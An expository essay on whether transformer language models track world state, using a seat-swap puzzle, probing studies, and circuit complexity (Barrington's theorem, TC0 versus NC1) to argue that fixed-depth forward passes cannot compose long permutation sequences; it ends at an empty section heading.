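# What fixed-depth limits imply for claims that language models track world state internally

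## The claim that predicting text requires tracking the world

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, one small piece at a time. State tracking means computing the current state of a situation from a starting state and a sequence of updates. Researchers have long disputed whether models must track state in order to predict text. More recently, circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much a computation can achieve in a few parallel steps, has given them a reason to doubt that models can always do so.

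A short story illustrates most of the difficulty. Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli sit in seats 1 to 5, in that order. The people in seats 1 and 3 trade places, then those in seats 3 and 5, then those in seats 2 and 3, and finally those in seats 3 and 4. Who is now in seat 3?

| | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 | Seat 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eli |
| After 1 and 3 trade | Chloe | Ben | Ana | Dev | Eli |
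| After 3 and 5 trade | Chloe | Ben | Eli | Dev | Ana |
| After 2 and 3 trade | Chloe | Eli | Ben | Dev | Ana |
| After 3 and 4 trade | Chloe | Eli | Dev | Ben | Ana |

The answer is Dev. All five people occupy seat 3 at some point, so knowing who has been there doesn't help, and the story never mentions Dev after the first sentence. The world state is the situation the text describes at a given point, which here is the seating plan.

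Researchers use puzzles like this because solving them requires little besides tracking. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses puzzles in which people in a line swap positions. It distinguishes updates that name the people who move from updates that name only the positions, as in the seat story, and leave the reader to work out who is standing there.

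### The argument from prediction

Suppose the story continues "The person in seat 3 is". The right next word is "Dev", and it seems that a system must have worked out the seating to produce it reliably. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, made the best-known version of this argument in a series of talks in 2023. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality", Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The standard illustration comes from Sutskever's conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective gathers everyone and is about to say the culprit's name, which the reader has to predict as the next word. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes the general claim from the same event, that the network learns "some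 representation of the process that produced the text".

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the same argument. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) quotes and disputes his claim that "if you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said".

Spelled out, and with "understanding" narrowed to something one can test, the prediction-requires-state argument goes like this:

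1. In some texts, the correct next word depends on the world state.
2. The model predicts the next word well, in those texts as in others.
3. Only a system that holds the world state can predict those words well.
4. Therefore the model holds the world state.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, and supporting it doesn't require puzzles. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gives the example of a chest that contains only a key. Once the text says that "you" pick up the key, the chest is empty, although no sentence mentions this, so it wouldn't make sense for the next sentence to have someone take an apple out of the chest.

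Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on what "well" means. Training rewards low average error over enormous amounts of text, and predicting most words in most texts doesn't require knowing a seating plan. A model could have an excellent average and still fail at seat 3. Sutskever nevertheless gave a practical reason to focus on prediction in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). He described prediction as the way to "operationalize understanding", because we can measure prediction error but have no clean measure of understanding.

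Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. A reader who has followed none of the clues may still name the culprit by guessing the least likely suspect. A more serious problem is that some trained networks predict well without an accurate internal model of the domain. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reviews the evidence from artificial domains and finds it mixed. Networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello developed internal representations of the board, but networks trained on routes through a city predicted almost perfectly even though their internal maps were spatially incoherent.

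In the talk with Huang, Sutskever says that more accurate prediction brings a higher-fidelity representation, which makes state a matter of degree. This claim is easier to defend than premise 3, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A seating plan that is right about seats 1, 2 and 5 but swaps the people in seats 3 and 4 is a fairly faithful representation, yet it gives the wrong answer when the question is who sits in seat 3 or seat 4.

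### Width and depth in a forward pass

Whether a model can hold the seating depends partly on how it computes. Nearly all large language models build on the transformer, a network design from 2017. The text first goes through a step that cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, describe a layer as two operations. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions. A feedforward step then transforms each position's vector separately. Leaving out some bookkeeping, for position $t$ and layer $l$:

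$$z_t^l = \mathrm{Attn}(x_t^l, \{x_1^l, \dots, x_{t-1}^l\}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = \mathrm{FF}(z_t^l)$$

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. The model then uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

The model's computation can be drawn as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell in row $l+1$ depends on row $l$ of its own column and of the columns to its left. It cannot use anything above row $l$, even if the network has already computed it. Information can therefore move any number of columns to the right in one step, but each step also moves it up a row. A longer story adds columns but no rows, because the designers fixed the number of rows before training. *Transforming Rank* (2026) puts the depth of frontier models at around a hundred layers.

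Suppose the network handles the seat story in the obvious way, one swap after another, and the seating after the first swap is ready at layer 5. The column for the second swap can use that result at layer 6 at the earliest, so the seating after the second swap is ready at layer 6 or above, and the seating after the third at layer 7 or above. At one layer per swap, a network with a hundred layers has none left for the ninety-seventh swap. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) states this generally. If each state depends on the previous state and the new input, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, then $s_t$ must lie deeper in the stack than $s_{t-1}$, and the network eventually runs out of layers.

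Fan and colleagues saw the effect of fixed depth in small models. They gave a transformer a hundred random moves on a small grid (step forward, turn left, turn right) and asked for the final position. It got 68 percent right. A variant that let low layers use the high-layer results of earlier positions got 100 percent. A second task required following the values of variables through a hundred simple program statements. Doubling the transformer's layers from four to eight raised accuracy from 33.7 to 47.4 percent with three variables but lowered it from 37.5 to 29.1 percent with five, so training does not always make good use of extra layers.

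A transformer does not always need one layer per swap. Mozer and colleagues point out that some problems need far fewer layers than updates, because a network can merge several updates and apply them together. A transformer also doesn't have to keep a running state. Every column has access to all the preceding text, so the network can in principle recompute the state from scratch whenever a prediction requires it. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with recurrent networks, which pass a stored state from each step to the next and lose whatever they did not store.

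### Seat swaps as algebra

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Swapping the people in seats 1 and 3 is a permutation of the five people, and so is moving everyone one seat to the right, with the last person moving to seat 1. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations of five objects, including the one that leaves everyone in place.

Composing two permutations means carrying out one and then the other, and the result is always a single permutation. Write $a$ for the trade between seats 1 and 3 and $b$ for the trade between seats 3 and 5. $ab$ means $a$ first and then $b$, following the left-to-right convention in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025). From the starting order, $ab$ sends Ana to seat 5, Eli to seat 3 and Chloe to seat 1, while $ba$ sends Ana to seat 3, Chloe to seat 5 and Eli to seat 1. The two sequences rotate the three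 people in opposite directions, so a network that only counted how often each trade occurs could not distinguish the two results.

The 120 permutations form a group, called $S_5$. This means that composing any two members gives a member of the group, one member changes nothing, each can be undone by a member of the group, and the bracketing of a sequence makes no difference, so $(ab)c = a(bc)$. The order of the sequence still matters. Because bracketing makes no difference, neighboring steps can be merged separately. One person can work out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, another can do the same for swaps 3 and 4, and a third can combine the two results.

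The word problem of a group is the task of computing the product of a sequence of its elements, called a word. In the seat story, the word has four elements, and their product is the permutation that moves the person in seat 1 to seat 5, seat 2 to seat 4, seat 3 to seat 1, seat 4 to seat 3 and seat 5 to seat 2. Applying that permutation to the starting order gives the final seating. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, treat state tracking in general this way, with updates as elements and the final state as their product. Their simplest example is a light switch that each update either flips or leaves unchanged, so the product depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

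To solve the word problem, a method has to be right for sequences of every length, which is a stricter requirement than passing any finite test. Changing the order of seat trades can also change the outcome, unlike changing the order of light switch flips. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four levels by the kind of assignment they resemble in a computer program. The easiest level is writing a fixed value once, and the hardest includes swapping the contents of two variables, as in a seat trade.

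### Three meanings of "tracks state internally"

Conclusion 4 has the model "holding" the state, and people who agree on that sentence may mean quite different things by it.

People who say that predicting text requires tracking the world may mean only that the model gives the right answers. By that standard, contemporary models do well with short stories. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote stories in which people carry objects between rooms and other places, and asked where an object ended up. Human accuracy in open recall, with limited reading time, fell from 87.2 percent on the simplest stories to 65.0 percent on stories with three objects in three locations. Two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed close to perfect accuracy on all the stories, including those with a fourth object, which the human participants were not given. But on the two harder levels of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and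 Benchmark*, the accuracy of frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI falls as sequences get longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems.

In a stronger sense, tracking the world means that the state can be found in the network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as "the chest is empty", from the activations. Li and colleagues did this with two models on transcripts of a text adventure game. For the better model, the probe got every tested fact right for 96.9 percent of objects and pairs of objects, but got the whole situation right only 53.8 percent of the time. The first figure somewhat overstates how well the model tracks state, since assuming that nothing had changed already scored 74.1 percent. Drożdż and Heilbron report that later work by Kim and Schuster traced most of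 the probe's accuracy to trivial cases. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use in its prediction, so Li, Guo and Andreas overwrite activations with values from a different input and check whether the output changes.

In the strongest sense of tracking, the network updates a representation of the state after each event in the text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested for this with stories about objects moving in and out of seven numbered boxes. At the last token before the answer, they trained some probes to predict which box each object was in, and others to predict whether an object was in the box the question asked about. In the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama, for objects mentioned in the story, the probes for all boxes stayed below 30 percent accuracy (chance is about 12 percent), while the probes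 for the queried box came close to 90 percent (chance is 50). Tang and colleagues conclude that the model does not keep a running record of the boxes, but gathers the relevant information once the question is clear. A linear probe's failure does not prove the information is absent, since the network might encode it in a form such a probe cannot read. However, they also found no sign of step-by-step updating at other positions or across successive layers.

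The seat story shows how someone can reach the right answer without tracking who is in each seat after every trade. Working backwards from the question, we see that the last trade moved someone from seat 4 to seat 3. No earlier trade involved seat 4, so that person is Dev, who started there. This takes one lookup and no information about the other four seats. Most long sequences of random swaps don't allow this shortcut, but many short ones do.

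If "holds the state" means only that the model gives the right answers, the conclusion repeats premise 2. If it means that the network has a readable state, or one that it updates event by event, the conclusion depends entirely on premise 3. The backwards solution is a counterexample to the event-by-event version.

The argument that language models track world state internally starts from the fact that they predict text very well. Yet each prediction comes from a forward pass with a fixed number of layers, and if a standard conjecture in circuit complexity is true, no fixed number of layers can compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations of five objects. If so, a single pass cannot reliably work out who sits where in a long enough story about people changing seats, and so cannot reliably predict a name that depends on the seating. In the same interview with Patel in which he equates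 good prediction with understanding, Sutskever also said that models are bad at multi-step reasoning "when they are not allowed to think out loud", meaning without a chain of thought (tokens the model writes before its answer and then takes back in as input).

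## Why composing permutations of five objects is hard for shallow computation

Following the seat story takes very little memory. A listener who hears the trades one at a time and only has to say where Ana ends up can remember her seat number, from 1 to 5, and change it whenever a trade involves her seat. A listener who has to report the whole seating must remember which of 120 arrangements currently holds, which fits in seven bits. Neither requirement grows with the length of the story. Computer scientists call such a listener a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input from left to right and changes state as it goes. Five states are enough to track Ana, and 120 are enough to track everyone.

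But the automaton takes a million steps to do this, and each step has to wait for the one before. A shallow computation can do many operations at once but must finish within a fixed number of steps. The main result about such computations and the five seats comes from a theorem that David Barrington proved in the mid-1980s.

### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that turns a fixed number of input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way from any input to the output. If all gates take the same time and can work simultaneously, size measures the total work and depth measures the time needed to produce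 the answer.

Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of any length needs a family of circuits, one for every length $n$. Complexity classes sort problems by how fast circuit size and depth have to grow with $n$. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) defines the classes below. They all require polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. The digit in each name is the power of $\log n$ that bounds the depth, so 0 means constant depth.

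| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | constant | Has any trade involved seat 4? |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | constant | Has someone flipped the light switch an odd number of times? |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | proportional to $\log n$ | Who is in seat 3 after $n$ trades among five people? |

In the AC0 example, a few gates per trade check whether the trade involves seat 4, and a single OR gate combines the results. As the story gets longer, the circuit gets wider but no deeper. AC0 also contains binary addition. Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that AC0 does not contain the light switch problem, which is known as parity. Their proofs do not depend on any conjecture.

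A majority gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. Wiring extra inputs permanently to 0 or 1 shifts the threshold, so the gate can also test whether at least $k$ of $n$ bits are 1, for any $k$. This makes parity easy to compute. For each odd $k$, the circuit checks that at least $k$ flips occurred but not $k+1$ or more, and an OR gate combines the results. With a thousand possible flips this takes about two thousand gates in four layers, and with a million it still takes four layers. Sorting and integer multiplication are also in TC0 but not in AC0.

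In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, so the output of a circuit of depth $d$ can depend on at most $2^d$ input bits. A circuit therefore needs at least logarithmic depth for its output to depend on the entire input. The five-seat problem is in NC1 because a circuit can merge neighboring trades in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on up a tree.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. As Dawar and Evans explain in *Characterizing NC1 with Typed Monoids*, a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can replace a majority gate, and stacking a constant number of these circuits keeps the depth logarithmic. Most researchers believe NC1 contains more than TC0, but the question is still open.

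### Computing with seat changes

No one has proved that constant-depth circuits with majority gates (TC0 circuits) cannot solve the five-seat problem. Barrington's theorem shows that the problem is as hard as any in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

Barrington proved that a machine whose memory holds one of just five symbols can decide whether most of its input bits are 1, and can solve every other problem in NC1, with a list of instructions of polynomial length. This surprised people because Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul had conjectured in 1983 that a machine with constant memory would need an exponentially long list for the first task. *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (Barrington, 1986) illustrates the intuition behind the conjecture with a chimpanzee that knows a fixed set of symbols, sees one black or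 white square at a time through a window, and follows written instructions, so it seems to have nowhere to keep a count of the black squares. The usual reference for the theorem is the journal version, *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC1* (1989).

The proof turns logical formulas into sequences of seat changes. A program here is a list of instructions, each naming one input bit and two permutations of the five seats. If the bit is 1, the people change seats according to the first permutation, and if it is 0, according to the second. Many instructions can name the same bit.

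The final seating encodes the formula's truth value. If the formula is false, the whole program must amount to the identity $e$, which leaves everyone in their original seat. If the formula is true, it must amount to a chosen 5-cycle, a permutation that moves all five people around a single loop. The 5-cycle $(1\,2\,3\,4\,5)$ sends the person in seat 1 to seat 2, the person in seat 2 to seat 3, and so on, with the person in seat 5 moving to seat 1.

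A formula that consists of a single bit needs one instruction: carry out the 5-cycle if the bit is 1, and otherwise do nothing.

Any 5-cycle can stand for "true". Renumbering the seats can turn any 5-cycle into any other, so applying the same renumbering to every instruction converts a program for one 5-cycle into a program of the same length for another.

NOT doesn't make the program longer either. Suppose a program gives the 5-cycle $\sigma$ for "true" and $e$ for "false". Following it with $\sigma^{-1}$, which undoes $\sigma$, gives $e$ for "true" and $\sigma^{-1}$ for "false". This switches the roles, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is also a 5-cycle. The program's last instruction can include the extra permutation.

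AND is the interesting case. Let

$$s = (1\,2\,3\,4\,5), \qquad t = (1\,3\,5\,4\,2).$$

To compute "$x$ and $y$", the program runs four instructions in order: $s$ if $x$ is true, $t$ if $y$ is true, $s^{-1}$ if $x$ is true, and $t^{-1}$ if $y$ is true. When both are true, all four moves happen:

| | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 | Seat 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eli |
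| After $s$ | Eli | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
| After $t$ | Ana | Chloe | Eli | Dev | Ben |
| After $s^{-1}$ | Chloe | Eli | Dev | Ben | Ana |
| After $t^{-1}$ | Dev | Chloe | Ana | Eli | Ben |

Ana has gone from seat 1 to seat 3, Chloe from 3 to 2, Ben from 2 to 5, Eli from 5 to 4 and Dev from 4 to 1. So

$$s\,t\,s^{-1}t^{-1} = (1\,3\,2\,5\,4),$$

which is a 5-cycle, as the encoding of "true" requires. If $x$ is false, the two moves that depend on $x$ drop out and leave $t\,t^{-1} = e$. If $y$ is false, what remains is $s\,s^{-1} = e$. If both are false, nobody moves at all. The result is a 5-cycle exactly when $x$ and $y$ are both true.

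The expression $s\,t\,s^{-1}t^{-1}$ is called the commutator of $s$ and $t$. It equals the identity exactly when $st = ts$, meaning the order of the two moves makes no difference. The construction therefore computes AND by using moves whose order matters.

The same construction works when $x$ and $y$ are themselves formulas, with a whole program replacing each of the four instructions. For example, "($x$ and $y$) and $z$" takes four instructions for the part in brackets, one for $z$, and five more for versions of each with the inverse output, for a total of ten. OR needs no separate construction, because "$x$ or $y$" means the same as "not (not $x$ and not $y$)".

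Each level of AND or OR gates makes the program at most four times as long, so a formula of depth $d$ becomes a product of at most $4^d$ permutations. For $d = 10$ that is about a million. If the depth grew in proportion to $n$, this bound would be exponential in $n$, but in NC1 the depth is at most $c \log_2 n$ for some constant $c$, and $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$, which is polynomial. Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, later reduced the length for a balanced formula of size $s$ from about $s^2$ in the original construction to about $s^{1.81}$.

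Given an input to any problem in NC1, we can look up the bit that each instruction refers to and write down the permutation it selects. This produces a long word in $S_5$ whose product gives the answer to the original problem. Each element of the word depends on a single bit, so a constant-depth circuit can write the entire word at once. Since every problem in NC1 can be translated into the word problem of $S_5$ this way, and the word problem is also in NC1, complexity theorists call it complete for NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no family of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve it.

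Completeness also makes the $S_5$ word problem a convenient starting point for showing that other tasks are hard. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to deciding which points can be reached in a directed graph, and then reduces that to finding the end of a chain.

The proof also shows that following one person is no easier than following all five, at least in the sense that matters here. A 5-cycle moves everybody, so the formula is false exactly when Ana is back in seat 1, and a circuit that could always locate Ana could evaluate every formula in NC1. The problem is also hard when people only trade seats in pairs, as in stories like the one about Ana and the others. Trading seats 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 4, then 1 and 5 has the same effect as $s$. Every permutation in Barrington's programs amounts to an even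 number of trades, at most four, and repeating a trade cancels it, so each instruction can be written as exactly four trades between two people.

### Why four seats are easier

The commutator trick needs two moves whose order matters, but that is not enough, because such moves also exist for three or four objects, where the trick fails.

The easiest case is a commutative group, in which order never matters. Suppose the only possible update is the rotation that moves everyone one seat to the right. The seating then depends only on the number of updates, modulo 5. If there are several kinds of update and all of them commute, a circuit can count each kind separately. Majority gates can do this counting in constant depth, so the word problem of every finite commutative group is in TC0. Barrington's AND would always come out false in such a group, because every commutator is the identity.

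With three people, order does matter, but two rounds of counting are still enough. Let $r$ move everyone one seat to the right, with seat 3 going to seat 1, and let $x$ trade seats 1 and 2. Together they generate all six permutations of three people. A rotation between two trades has the opposite effect: $x\,r\,x = r^{-1}$. Each trade therefore reverses the direction in which later rotations count. Take the sequence

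$$r\;x\;r\;r\;x\;r.$$

The first rotation comes before any trade and counts +1. The next two come after one trade and count −1 each. The last comes after two trades and counts +1. The total is 0 and the number of trades is even, so everyone is back where they started. Moving Ana, Ben and Chloe through the six steps confirms this.

This computation is shallow because a circuit can find the directions of all the rotations at once, by checking for each one whether the number of earlier trades is even or odd. It then adds the signed rotations modulo 3. If the total number of trades is odd, it applies one trade at the end.

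Barrington generalizes this method. Suppose a group $G$ contains a smaller group $N$ such that $b\,n\,b^{-1}$ is in $N$ for every $n$ in $N$ and every $b$ in $G$. Suppose also that one can write every element of $G$ as a power of a single element $a$ followed by an element of $N$. In the example, $a$ is the trade $x$ and $N$ consists of the rotations. If the $i$-th update is $g_i = a^{k_i} n_i$, and $b_i = a^{k_1 + \dots + k_i}$ collects the powers of $a$ so far, then

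$$g_1 g_2 \cdots g_m = (b_1 n_1 b_1^{-1})(b_2 n_2 b_2^{-1}) \cdots (b_m n_m b_m^{-1})\, b_m.$$

The circuit can compute all the $b_i$ at the same time by counting, because each depends only on a sum modulo a fixed number. Every bracket is an element of $N$, so this leaves a word problem in a smaller group, and the circuit can apply the same method again. The number of rounds depends on the group, not on the length of the word.

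A group that can be taken apart completely in this way is called solvable. Equivalently, a group is solvable if repeatedly replacing it with the subgroup generated by its commutators eventually leaves only the identity.

The group $S_4$, which contains the 24 permutations of four objects, is solvable. Four seats can be divided into two pairs in three ways, since seat 1 can be paired with seat 2, 3 or 4. Every permutation of the seats also permutes these three pairings, so a circuit can begin by working out what happens to the pairings, which is the three-object problem again. The permutations that leave all three pairings in place are the identity and the three double trades, such as trading 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. These four commute with one another, so a last round of counting can handle them. The group therefore has three commutative layers, one for each factor in $24 = 2 \times 3 \times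 4$.

These layers also show why Barrington's AND fails on four objects. Every commutator in $S_4$ is an even permutation, so an AND always outputs one of the 12 even permutations. If both inputs to a second AND come from earlier ANDs, its output is a commutator of even permutations, which is either a double trade (two swaps of separate pairs) or the identity. Double trades commute, so a third level always gives the identity, whatever the inputs were, and "true" is no longer encoded.

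The failure of one trick doesn't rule out others, and Barrington's thesis lists the power of width-four permutation programs as an open problem. But constant-depth circuits can solve the $S_4$ word problem by counting, so that problem can be complete for NC1 only if TC0 and NC1 are equal.

With five objects, the process stops after one step. Splitting off the layer that records whether a permutation is odd or even reduces the 120 elements of $S_5$ to the 60 elements of $A_5$, but the commutators of $A_5$ generate all of $A_5$ again. In the worked example, $s$ and $t$ are both even permutations, and their commutator is another 5-cycle. Renumbering the seats produces every other 5-cycle in the same way, and products of 5-cycles give all 60 elements. ANDs can therefore be nested to any depth without the permutation that represents "true" becoming the identity.

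Barrington also proved that the hardness of $S_5$ depends only on its being nonsolvable. The word problem of any nonsolvable finite group is complete for NC1, by an argument much like the one for five seats. In a group with $g$ elements, an element may be a product of up to $g$ commutators rather than one, so the bound on the program's length becomes $(4g)^d$, which is still polynomial when $d$ is logarithmic.

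### Which finite-state machines fit in constant depth

Repeating a seat trade undoes it, but many events in stories can't be undone. If someone repaints a door green, the old color can't be recovered from the new one. To cover such events, the theory extends from groups to finite automata in general.

A regular language is a set of sequences that some finite automaton can recognize, such as all sequences of trades that leave Ana in seat 3. Each sequence maps every state the automaton might start in to the state it ends in. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes the standard construction of the language's syntactic monoid, which is the set of all these maps for the smallest automaton that recognizes the language. A monoid is like a group except that its elements need not have inverses, so it can include operations like "paint it green" that can't be undone. Some of its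 elements may still form groups, and how hard the language is to recognize depends on these groups.

Updates that overwrite the state are easy to handle in parallel. To find the door's present color, a circuit can check all mentions of painting at once and pick the one with no later mention. This takes constant depth, even without gates that count. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to show that any automaton without a nonsolvable group breaks down into memory units, which hold the last value written, and counters that work modulo a fixed number. The number of layers in this decomposition depends on the number of states, not on the length of the input.

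Barrington, Denis Thérien and colleagues turned this into a classification of regular languages in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A regular language is in TC0 if every group inside its syntactic monoid is solvable, and it is complete for NC1 if the monoid contains a nonsolvable group. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, the regular languages in TC0 are exactly those whose syntactic monoids contain only solvable groups.

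The solvable languages lie in ACC0, a class contained in TC0 that adds to AC0 only gates that count modulo a fixed number. TC0's majority gates can also compare counts of any size, for example to decide whether more than half the squares are black. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this extra ability doesn't let constant-depth circuits recognize any more regular languages.

*Logic Meets Algebra*, a survey of the links between automata and logic, gives a related theorem that requires no conjecture. It concerns statements about a sequence that use only "there is a position", "every position", comparisons of which position comes first, and counts of positions modulo a fixed number. Such statements can define a regular language exactly when its monoid is solvable. Some statement of this kind can therefore express "Ana ends up in seat 3" when four people trade seats, but none can when five people do, however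 long the statement is.

The five-seat problem also matters for the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Göller and Manuel (2026) note in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* that if the two classes differ, some NC1-complete regular language lies outside TC0. Anyone trying to prove the conjecture could therefore study only finite automata, and the automaton that follows Ana would be enough.

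This hardness requires at least five states, because all groups of permutations of four or fewer objects are solvable. Liu and colleagues say the smallest nonsolvable automaton has 60 states, the number of elements in $A_5$. That count is correct for a machine whose state is the whole arrangement, but a machine that tracks one object needs only five states, and its updates generate the same group.

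The obstacle is depth, not the total amount of computation. Göller and Manuel point out that every regular language has circuits whose size grows linearly with input length and whose depth grows logarithmically. For the five seats, doubling the number of trades therefore roughly doubles the number of gates and adds a constant number of layers. If the depth is fixed, no polynomial number of extra gates can make up for the missing layers unless TC0 and NC1 are equal.

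## Why a transformer's forward pass counts as shallow computation

The hardness of the five-seat problem concerns circuits whose gates handle single bits, while a transformer multiplies, adds, exponentiates and divides numbers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows that the entire forward pass can still be rebuilt out of majority gates if the transformer's numbers are not too long. The circuit's depth depends on the number of transformer layers but not on the length of the text, so constant-depth circuits can compute anything that such a transformer can with a fixed number of layers.

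### Rebuilding a layer out of gates

The construction limits each value in the network to at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $c$ is a constant. With a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so $c = 2$ allows about 40 bits. The whole vector at a position counts as one value, so it can hold pointers to a few other positions but not a copy of the text.

An attention head gives each pair of positions $i$ and $j$ a score $s(h_i, h_j)$, which determines how much position $i$ takes from the vector at position $j$. The head's output is a weighted average:

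$$a_i = \sum_j \frac{s(h_i, h_j)}{Z_i}\, h_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_j s(h_i, h_j).$$

In a standard transformer, the score is the exponential of a dot product, and dividing by $Z_i$ makes the weights add up to 1. The feedforward step then computes the new vector at position $i$ from the outputs of all the heads and the old vector $h_i$.

Apart from the two sums, every operation here has a fixed number of inputs, so a lookup table can replace it. A value with $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible settings. The table has one AND gate for each setting, which outputs 1 for that setting alone, and one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the settings where that bit should be 1. Including NOT gates at the bottom, any such function takes three levels and a polynomial number of gates. The exponential, the division and the feedforward step all become tables.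 The term $\frac{s}{Z_i} h_j$ depends on three values, so its table has $n^{3c}$ rows. For a thousand tokens and $c = 2$ that is $10^{18}$ rows, too many to build, but the argument only requires the size to be polynomial.

The sums have up to $n$ terms, and a table for $n$ values would need exponentially many rows, so the circuit uses majority gates to add them. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on a standard result that TC0 circuits can add $n$ numbers with $n$ binary digits each. One way is to cut the digits of every number into blocks of about $\log_2 n$ digits. Within one block, the $n$ numbers add up to less than $2n^2$. A majority gate can test whether this total is at least $k$ if each digit worth $2^j$ feeds into it $2^j$ times, and running the test for every possible $k$ in parallel gives the total. The total has at most twice as many digits as the block, so it extends only into the next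 block. The totals of the even-numbered blocks therefore fit side by side in one long number, and those of the odd-numbered blocks fit in another. Adding these two numbers is ordinary binary addition, which doesn't require majority gates.

Attention adds fractions, which a computer stores as $m \cdot 2^e$. Merrill and Sabharwal split $c \log_2 n$ bits evenly between $m$ and the exponent $e$. Their circuit multiplies the fractions by a common power of 2 to make them whole numbers, adds them exactly and rounds the result. An exponent with $\frac{c}{2} \log_2 n$ bits is at most about $n^{c/2}$, so the whole numbers have polynomially many digits. If exponents had $n$ bits, the whole numbers could have exponentially many digits and the circuit would be too large.

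Each transformer layer thus takes three tables (for the scores, the weighted vectors and the feedforward step) and two rounds of addition. Write $d_\oplus$ for the depth of the circuit that adds. One more table at the start encodes the tokens and their positions, so a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

If addition took ten levels of gates, a hundred-layer transformer would become a circuit with 2,903 levels, whether the story had four seat trades or four million.

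### The theorem for the five seats

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* proves, as its main theorem, that a logspace-uniform family of fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute the same function as any transformer with $d$ layers and $c \log n$ bits of precision, where $n$ is the input length. Threshold gates are majority gates with an adjustable cutoff. Logspace-uniform means that a single machine, with memory proportional to $\log n$, can write out the circuit for each input length.

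Combined with Barrington's theorem, this limits what a transformer can track. Liu and colleagues state the limit for any nonsolvable automaton, such as the one that follows Ana through the five seats. Unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer with $O(\log T)$ bits of precision, depth independent of $T$ and width polynomial in $T$ can simulate the automaton on sequences of length $T$ when $T$ is sufficiently large. Simulating it means giving the correct state after each of the $T$ updates, for every possible sequence.

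So if TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer of this kind will get someone's seat wrong in some long enough story. The length required can vary from model to model, and the theorem doesn't specify it. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may handle such problems easily when $n$ is small.

The result also applies only to a single prediction, because a model that reads back its own output is doing a different kind of computation. However, *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any constant number of passes still amounts to a constant-depth circuit, because the depths of the passes add up to another constant. This holds even if the model picks its tokens at random.

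Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's parallel processing of all positions, which also makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. They suggest that any equally parallel design would face similar limits.

### What the bound depends on

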